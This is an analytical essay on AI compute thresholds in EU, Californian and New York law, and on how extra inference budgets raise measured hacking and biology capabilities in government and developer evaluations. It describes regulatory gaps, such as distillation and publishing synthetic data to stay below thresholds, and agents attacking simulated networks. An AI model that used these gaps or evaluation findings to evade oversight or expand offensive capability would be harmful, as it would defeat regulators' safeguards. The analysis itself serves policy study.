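The exclusion for parent models could matter more. Suppose the developer of Model A has it write 10 trillion tokens of private text and trains a smaller model, with 20 billion active parameters, on all of it. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on it takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the small model's total is 3.2 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. That total excludes the 9 × 10^24 FLOP that went into Model A, although much of the small model's skill comes from Model A. Erben and colleagues warned that every definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to find methods that satisfy its wording but avoid its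 purpose. Developers already use distillation to save money, so they would do it even without that encouragement.

The count excludes inference for customers, because the recital covers compute only up to deployment and a customer's request doesn't change the model. This isn't explicit in the guidelines, but it is hard to read them any other way.

### Model A crosses the European threshold

Model A starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Its developer adds a small round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 250 billion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. The model then writes 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and the developer trains it on the best tenth.

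| Step | FLOP used | FLOP counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing attempts | 5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^22 | 9.05 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: learning from them | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Training on the best tenth | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
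| Answering customers with 45 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | 0 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The additions come to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and put Model A over the threshold. The developer could have foreseen this and would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. Serving customers then uses as much compute as the original training did, but none of it is added to the total.

Whether Model A crosses the threshold depends on how synthetic data is counted. If only the tenth that the developer kept had counted, generating the data would have added 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24, and Model A would have finished at 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. The developer could also stay below it by publishing all 5 trillion tokens, because generating them would then not count and the total would be 9.5 × 10^24. Most companies would presumably rather accept the duties than give the data to their competitors,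 but a developer of open-weight models might publish it anyway.

The guidelines also allow for estimation error. Developers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a developer who honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines give the formula 6 × N × D, with N as the total number of parameters, only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Applying it to Model A, which has a trillion parameters, would give 9 × 10^25, ten times too high.

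### When another company does the extra training

If another company downloads Model A and gives it the same extra training, on a plain reading nobody has to notify the Commission about the modified model, even though training it took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what the extra training took, so the second company is not a provider. The original developer doesn't have to notify the Commission either, because its own total is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

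If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider takes on all the duties for the new version.

The Commission chose a third because it expected a modification of that size to change a model's capabilities or risks significantly. It admits that few modifications reach that size today and calls the rule forward-looking. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training, which suggests that a third is too high. If a separate company had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1, one of the largest jumps in capability of that year would have fallen below the one-third limit. The rule is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still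 decide that such a change was significant, but a company reading the guidelines would have little reason to expect that.

A company that takes an open-weight model and runs it with far more inference has not modified it at all.

### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not mention synthetic data. The computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts, since the attempts are part of that process, but it is less clear whether the computation used to generate a separate dataset does.

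| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California's SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest rules | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts by name |
| Synthetic data | Counts if private, including discards | Not mentioned |
| Inference in deployment | Does not count | Does not count |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties |

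In California, a developer's duties also depend on its revenue. Developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of models above the threshold must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Revenue roughly tracks how much inference a company sells, but it doesn't measure how much compute the model uses on any one task. At 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, Model A is at about a tenth of the Californian threshold, so the law doesn't cover its developer, however much the company earns.

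The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same figure of 10^26 operations, but also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from a model above the threshold, if their own compute cost more than $5 million. That would cover some of the small models that the Commission's exclusion for parent models leaves out. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that moved it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test.

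### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can also designate a model for the stricter class, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel set up under the Act. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the tools a model has access to and how many businesses use it. Designation is the main way the Act can cover a highly capable model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1.

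Designation takes effect more slowly than the threshold. A developer who crosses 10^25 FLOP has duties immediately and should have notified the Commission in advance. A designated developer has duties only once the Commission informs it of the decision. For an open-weight model that may be too late, since anyone who wanted a copy will already have one. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

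The Commission also has to find out about the model. The Act lets it set benchmarks and other indicators of high-impact capabilities, but the Commission confirms that until it does, only training compute triggers the duty to notify. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, even if the model turns out to rival the best on the market.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators catch false reports by investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared training compute. This might also help with inference compute, because a model tested with a very large token budget would stand out in the same way, even if its developer had reported everything correctly. Regulators would need to know the token budget to distinguish this from a false report, but both cases would be worth a closer look.

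The bigger difficulty is that the Commission can classify a model on capability only by showing that it is equivalent to the most advanced ones. As those improve, a model that could give real help to an attacker may fall further behind them and still be just as dangerous. The Commission could perhaps rely on the model's impact instead. The classification rules also don't specify how much inference a model should get when the Commission compares it with others, which could determine whether Model A looks mediocre or close to the frontier.

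New indicators could settle some of this, but they did not seem imminent at the start of 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed systemic-risk criteria among the lower priorities. It was unclear whether that ruled them out for the year.

### The dispute over raising the threshold

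The same note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority. The European Commission acknowledges that it must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. One argument for lowering it is that better methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. But a fixed threshold also covers more models every year, including some that are no longer near the frontier, which is an argument for raising it.

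Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, even though they found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They attributed this to reasoning at inference time, synthetic data and self-play, which all improve models outside the traditional pre-training run. They added that frequent updates make it hard to say when one model ends and another begins. Their finding is more of an expert judgement than a measurement. Of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published much about its methods, so the researchers relied partly on informal conversations with company employees. They also say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

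The recommendation makes sense if the threshold is meant to pick out a few leading models for a regulator with limited staff. It does not show that models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are safe. Extra inference makes that range more of a concern, because the usual exchange rate lets a model near the bottom of it match one near the top on many tasks at little cost per answer. Model A, at 1.05 × 10^25, would drop out of the stricter class. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some models and point out that the Commission can still designate them. A higher threshold would therefore give the Commission more models to watch for and designate individually, without an agreed set of capability criteria.

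They also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. This would keep the number of covered models manageable as long as developers kept enlarging their training runs. If developers improved their models mainly through inference instead, the threshold would stay the same while the models below it became more capable.

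In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, compared with roughly 20 that appeared to be above it at the end of 2024. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Critics worry about outdated rules, but developers also need to know in advance which rules will apply to a training run that takes months to plan.

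EU legislators left the figure unchanged when they amended the AI Act that summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendments postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but do not touch Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold, the designation power and the duties for systemic-risk models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, does not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

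The legislators restated how the Commission can change the threshold. The Commission adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object. Either of them can extend that period by another three months. An act that reached them after September 2026 could take effect before the end of the year only if both said early that they would not object. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and indicators, so it could account for what a model does with more inference without a new law.

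## 2026: Dangerous capabilities measured at larger inference budgets

An indicator of what a model can do with more inference must be based on tests of dangerous capabilities at several token budgets. Many of the most detailed public tests of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. AISI has focused on hacking, where software can immediately check whether an attack worked.

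### Hacking tasks at up to 50 million tokens

Evaluators limit the tokens, turns, time or money an AI agent may use on a task, partly to keep tests affordable. The exact limit used to matter little because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so larger budgets mostly prolonged failed attempts. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models released since November 2025 seemed able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

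AISI did the study with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models. Each ran part of its private test suite on older and newer models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. Fifty million tokens are far more than a model can take in at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses earlier parts of the record to make room for new work.

Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That budget increase is 25-fold, or a little over four and a half doublings, so each doubling would add about five percentage points.

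The larger runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular paid under $1 per run on easier tasks, up to $20 on most hard ones and close to $100 on a few. Evaluators spend much more in total because they run many tasks several times each, while an attacker may need only one success.

Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a million tokens cost 20 cents and every attempt uses its whole budget. If a hard task succeeds 2% of the time with 10 million tokens, each success costs $100. If 50 million tokens raise the rate to 40%, each success costs $25. If 100 million raise it only to 42%, the cost rises to about $48, because most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that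 cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult tasks, and the budget where it is lowest is a sensible one for evaluators to use.

AISI had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inference gain, which comes from using more compute when a model runs, from systems gain, which comes from software added around a trained model. AISI's results mix the two, because without a technique like compaction the model would fill its context window long before it used up its token budget.

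### Attacks on simulated networks

Most hacking tasks in evaluation suites test one skill at a time, but a real attack is a long chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks that require such a chain. The full attack takes 32 steps on the first, a company network, and 7 on the second, an industrial control system.

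Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and the researchers saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. The 59% is presumably a relative increase in completed steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the company network with 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would take it to between 15 and 16.

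Better models made a bigger difference than bigger budgets did. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o had averaged only 1.7 steps. But Opus 4.6 came out 18 months after GPT-4o, while anyone with access to a model can raise its token budget tenfold within a day.

The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps on the company network, and the newest models averaged fewer than two steps on the industrial system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

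AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could finish the company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation with a limit of 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions, even for a model that succeeds more than half the time with enough tokens. The networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them, so finishing one does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

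### Time horizons at different budgets

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 80% in AISI's work. To estimate it, evaluators assign each task in a suite a human completion time, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is where the curve crosses 80%. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. That is how long a human expert would need, and the model may take much more or less time.

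The time horizon depends heavily on the token budget. According to AISI, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon of the most capable recent models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, where the trend among models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

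The direction of the change is well supported, but its exact size is not, because the 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took a human 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in that suite. AISI also wrote then that success rates without the limit of 2.5 million tokens were too high for it to calculate horizons. Its later estimate uses a statistical method that accounts for runs stopped by the budget, but no method can make up for a lack of long tasks.

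AISI keeps the small budget in its main series so that it can compare new models with old ones. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a reader who takes the horizon as the most a model can do will underestimate the model. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the token limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

### Why longer tasks need more tokens

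An agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. A longer job takes more of these turns and involves more failed attempts to recover from. Budgets of this kind normally count the record of earlier turns each time the model rereads it, so the total grows quickly even when the model writes little.

AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, a non-profit that also measures time horizons. The minimum grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, reaching millions of tokens for an hour-long task. Since the pattern holds even for the successes that used the fewest tokens, it probably reflects the amount of work in the task and not just agents wasting tokens. Tasks varied a lot around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software.

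A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, but other factors also limit the model. By AISI's estimates, a 20-fold increase in budget lengthens the horizon about seven times, when it should lengthen it about 20 times if budget were the only limit. Longer tasks also give the model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from.

This partly supports Redwood Research's objection that bigger tasks simply use more compute. Some of the apparent inference scaling in these results reflects budgets that became large enough to complete the task. The objection matters for explaining why capability has grown, but much less for judging danger, because an attacker gets the same result either way.

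### What newer models do with a larger budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) investigates why newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. The main experiment tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks that don't involve hacking. The other two benchmarks were AISI's hacking tasks and the simulated company network.

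In the main experiment, each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it reported only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it kept giving the same one. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any answer was correct. This scoring suits hacking, where an attacker can see which answer works, better than it suits questions whose answers the user can't check.

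The researchers then split the improvement between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two attempts, how reliably it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on three of them, including hacking, the gain was clearly concentrated on harder tasks. Newer models were more reliable on every benchmark except one in medicine, and they used fewer tokens on four of the six.

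Newer models do better at large budgets mainly because they can finish tasks that older models could not finish at any tested budget. The results also suggest that newer models are better at staying on course during a single long attempt. Splitting the same budget into ten shorter attempts helped them less than it helped older models, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse that way. With only six models, these patterns are suggestive at best. AISI found that newer models still do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

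### Gains outside hacking

The next table shows how much the score on each benchmark in the main experiment rose when McFadyen and colleagues exceeded the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, at most | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
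| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Performance on the two software benchmarks improved little because evaluators already run them with large budgets. AISI reports that it rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

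HealthBench scores levelled off for a different reason. All six models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens, though they were allowed up to 10 million. The model answers medical questions without tools, and another model grades its answers against criteria written by doctors. Because the model can't test its advice, further thinking adds little once it has written down what it knows. In the runs without feedback, every attempt ended because the model was repeating itself. McFadyen and colleagues add that the grader or the agent software may also have held scores down.

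Splitting the budget among ten separate attempts did help, raising the share of HealthBench tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. Someone still has to recognise the good answer, which a doctor might be able to do but a layperson might not. Medicine is a better guide than hacking to dangers such as help with a pathogen, because medical answers, like answers about pathogens, are slow to check. Longer thinking may therefore add less to pathogen work than to hacking, but HealthBench doesn't test weapons knowledge, so the comparison could be wrong.

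### Biology and chemistry

None of the seven benchmarks measures whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. Public evidence on that comes mostly from system cards, the reports developers publish when they release a model. These sometimes compare one model at two settings, which is much less informative than a curve over many inference budgets.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a version of Gemini 2.5 that follows several lines of thought in parallel. This version scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and beat the best earlier model on every biology and chemistry benchmark in the card. Google judged that Deep Think had reached an early alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning the model may be near the level at which it could substantially help someone with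 few resources cause mass casualties. Google added safeguards and said it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached that level.

The card cannot show how much of the change came from extra inference, because Google had also given Deep Think new reinforcement learning and a collection of worked mathematics solutions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model run with more parallel inference compute. One multiple-choice test covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print and needed to make a biological weapon. Experts scored 80%. GPT-5.5 scored lower than that when OpenAI excluded the questions it refused to answer, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. On a general biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%. The older GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, so moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro added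 about five times as many percentage points as moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

The Pro setting scored less than two points above the expert baseline, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether someone could carry out the work in a laboratory. The result also had no practical effect, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its rules call for extra safeguards.

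More training can improve a model's biological skills while reducing the inference it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* describes a version of GPT-5.5 with additional biology training that beats the ordinary model on useful biological tasks, often with fewer tokens. Fast, cheap models have also reached the same danger category, High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), released in May, describes the first of OpenAI's Instant models to receive that rating. In July, OpenAI gave it to all three models in a new family, including the fastest and cheapest, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

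The evidence is thinnest in chemistry. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests because it considers biological threats more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for both biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind left the open-ended chemistry assessment of Deep Think to outside testers.

### One model on both sides of a danger line

Suppose Model A matches AISI's illustration, succeeding 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, and a regulator considers 20% dangerous. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points, Model A reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator would therefore pass the model if testing stopped at 10 million tokens but not if it continued to 50 million.

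Both evaluators are testing the same model, so a training-compute threshold can't reflect the difference. A capability threshold can, but only if it specifies an inference budget. A 20% success rate, for example, doesn't fully describe a danger without the budget at which it was measured.

The choice of budget depends on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could do, while results at small budgets show what almost anyone could do. At AISI's prices, this distinction is not yet very sharp, because an ordinary criminal could afford a $10 run, and a hundred such runs cost only $1,000.

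More inference does not push a model past every capability threshold. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 had reached "Critical", the most dangerous level in OpenAI's rules, by having the model look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, with a large amount of inference and automatic checks along the way. The model did not produce a working attack of critical severity against any of the programs in their standard configurations. Training compute also still matters, since models trained with more of it score higher at any inference budget in MIRI's data.

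### Budgets in company safety frameworks

The leading developers use their own rules, based on capability tests, to decide when a model is dangerous. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at ICML 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety. He called for curves of performance against compute and for safety frameworks that account for realistic use with a lot of inference. Caparelli Piochi goes further and says that developers' scaling policies and the EU's AI Act both assume that capability is determined mainly during training.

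OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks specific kinds of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about legal compliance, says that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the Preparedness Framework also treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. The GPT-5.5 system card repeats this warning and lists longer runs among the things that could reveal more capability.

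Brown's criticism is still persuasive. A lower bound doesn't show how much higher the real capability might be, and a developer has to decide on safeguards using the number it has. OpenAI also generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and tests the Pro setting separately only where it thinks the difference could matter. The biochemistry scores show that the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro can be several times larger than the gap between two generations of models.

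Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which applied when Deep Think came out, said that evaluators should try to give models suitable supporting software and other enhancements. This would cover some of what a determined user might do, but the word "suitable" lets evaluators choose the token budget. Version 3.1, which has since replaced it, describes its underlying research as early and still developing. How far the criticism applies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains an open question.

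A company is likely to test a model again when it releases a new version as a separate product. For example, Google ran its full evaluations on Deep Think because it differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google noticed the difference because it was about to release Deep Think separately. No release prompts a new evaluation when a customer gives an existing model ten times as many tokens, or when someone does the same with a downloaded copy.

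## 2026: Whether training compute still limits what inference can achieve

Extra tokens after release would worry regulators less if training compute limited what a model could do with them. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then improve with more tokens but never become dangerous, and a low enough threshold would still work. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla looked for such a limit in August 2026, in a project for a fellowship at MIRI that doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views. MIRI proposes an international agreement prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would achieve little if people could make up for the missing training by running smaller models for longer.

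### Scores at each level of training compute

Ruiloba Portilla used existing test results rather than running models himself. The results came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and records how many tokens they generate, and he matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main comparison uses GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the models by training compute into groups half an order of magnitude wide, and divided the runs into eight bands by number of tokens. He then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

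Groups of models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These counts seem to cover all 198 questions on the test, which would mean about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question, or fewer if Artificial Analysis asked each question more than once. Both are far below the millions of tokens an agent uses on one hacking task.

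### The exchange rate in tokens and in FLOP

Ruiloba Portilla concludes from these two counts that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, and the base-10 logarithm of 14.4 is 1.16. Rounding can't explain the difference, since a rate of 1.4 would require 2.8 million tokens. The error may come from mistaking "14 times" for "1.4 orders of magnitude". The corrected figure is still within the range of 1 to 2 that Villalobos and Atkinson gave in 2023, but near the bottom.

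Both figures count tokens, and a token from a smaller model takes less computation. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as Chinchilla's law implies, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. The table applies this to Model A and a rival model with ten times its training compute.

| | Model A | Larger rival |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
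| Active parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Tokens for an equally good answer | 7,200 | 500 |
| Inference compute for that answer | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP |

Model A writes 14.4 times as many tokens but uses only 4.6 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. The token ratio matters to someone who already has Model A and wants to know how much longer to run it. For choosing between the two models, the compute ratio is more relevant because it is closer to the difference in cost. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, Model A's longer answer costs less than one cent.

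The square-root rule is doubtful for current models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size Chinchilla's law recommends, as developers train them on more text to make them cheaper to run. If small and large models shrank equally, the calculation would still hold. But two OpenAI models in his data, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in active parameters (3.6 billion and 5.1 billion). With that ratio of parameters, the GPQA figures would give a tenfold difference in inference FLOP, or a rate of almost exactly 1.

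So the current rate in FLOP is probably between 0.66 and 1, which would make inference a slightly better substitute for training than the 2023 rule of thumb suggested. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because each group spans half an order of magnitude. Models from two groups that are nominally ten times apart can therefore differ in training compute by about 3 to 30 times. The same token counts would give a rate in tokens of 2.3 if the difference were 3 times, and 0.8 if it were 30 times.

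The training compute figures for most closed models are also estimates, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that the errors are large enough to change the result. In his long-document test, the group with less training compute needed about ten times as many tokens, which gives a rate of 1.

### What released models cannot separate

Developers who train models with 10^25 FLOP usually also have more money, researchers and good data than those who train with 10^24. If those advantages explain part of the gap between the models, inference has less missing training compute to make up for, and the true exchange rate is lower than the comparison implies.

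The bias can also run the other way, making training compute look less valuable than it is. A model that scores 70% on GPQA Diamond after only 10^24 FLOP of training is probably recent, so it may have benefited from better methods than the larger models it matches. It may also have learned from the outputs of a bigger model whose training compute isn't counted in its total. Published scores don't show which bias is larger. Ord faced the same difficulty when he considered extending his study of Claude to later reasoning models. Released models include improvements from many sources, so an outsider can't isolate the effect of more reinforcement learning.

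In a clean test, one developer would train a series of models with the same data and methods, varying only the compute, and then run each at many token budgets. Jones did this for Hex. The closest thing in Ruiloba Portilla's data is the gpt-oss pair, which OpenAI released on the same day with the same three settings for reasoning effort (low, medium and high). The larger model scored higher at every token budget, which supports the ranking by training compute better than the mixed groups do.

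How much each model gained from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. In general, harder tests favoured the larger model.

On hard tasks, inference is therefore a poorer substitute for training, because the smaller model falls further behind as both think for longer. Ruiloba Portilla at one point concludes the reverse, that the substitution works best on harder tasks, but his own results don't support that. The fivefold figure is also fragile, because he calculated each model's gain from just two effort settings, and the ratio becomes very large whenever the smaller model barely improves.

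### Where the curves flatten

In every half-year Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they reached their best score at a higher number of tokens than earlier models did. He infers that, if the pattern holds, there is a limit to how much inference can add to a given amount of training compute. He thinks this slightly weakens Ord's example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27.

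His curves are weak evidence of a ceiling for any one model, because each joins the scores of different models. The band with the most tokens may contain models that use more tokens than they need. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so the best models' curves must flatten as they approach it. The data leaves out repeated sampling with a way to pick the right answer, which produced the largest gains in programming. He lists this method as a subject for further study.

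"Diminishing returns" can also mean two things. The score may keep rising by, say, ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens, so that each additional token adds less than the one before. Or the score may have reached a plateau, where even another tenfold increase adds almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having plateaued when its score is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase at the largest budget tested.

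By that standard, all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. TerminalBench scores had risen only 1.3 points beyond the usual budget, but the budget had only grown from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. On the simulated company network, two of five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have run into steps it couldn't do, while Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

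### Single answers and long tasks

Both studies include Humanity's Last Exam, and the results show how much a plateau depends on the way evaluators run a test. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs, no model levelled off before the usual budget of 64,000 tokens. When the software gave no feedback on whether an answer was right, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens. With that feedback, two were still improving at that point, and the average gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 points instead of 8.3.

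Without tools or feedback, as on HealthBench, a model soon runs out of things to try. Each time an agent acts, it gets new information, such as an error message, a list of files or a password that works. Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps in the same way, but less.

Longer tasks also need more tokens, so scores on a suite of them keep rising as a larger budget brings more within reach. Returns can still get worse. Redwood Research expects that, in fields where answers are easy to check, models will eventually need about eight times the inference to double the length of task they can do. At that rate, AISI's 20-fold increase in budget would have lengthened the time horizon about 2.7 times. AISI estimated that it grew roughly sevenfold, so its hacking agents did not seem to have reached that stage.

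Some agents stop improving entirely as they are given more inference compute. METR runs agents on software tasks until their time horizons stop growing. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) found that every model on METR's chart of performance against cost eventually levelled off, while human experts kept completing longer tasks for more money. The chart covers models up to GPT-5, and a few curves turn upwards at the very end because the models held back their answers until the last moment. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 levelled off earlier than most of the newer models. Older models therefore reached a limit on some long tasks that more spending on inference did not overcome, and evaluators may not yet have used large enough budgets to find the limit of the newer ones.

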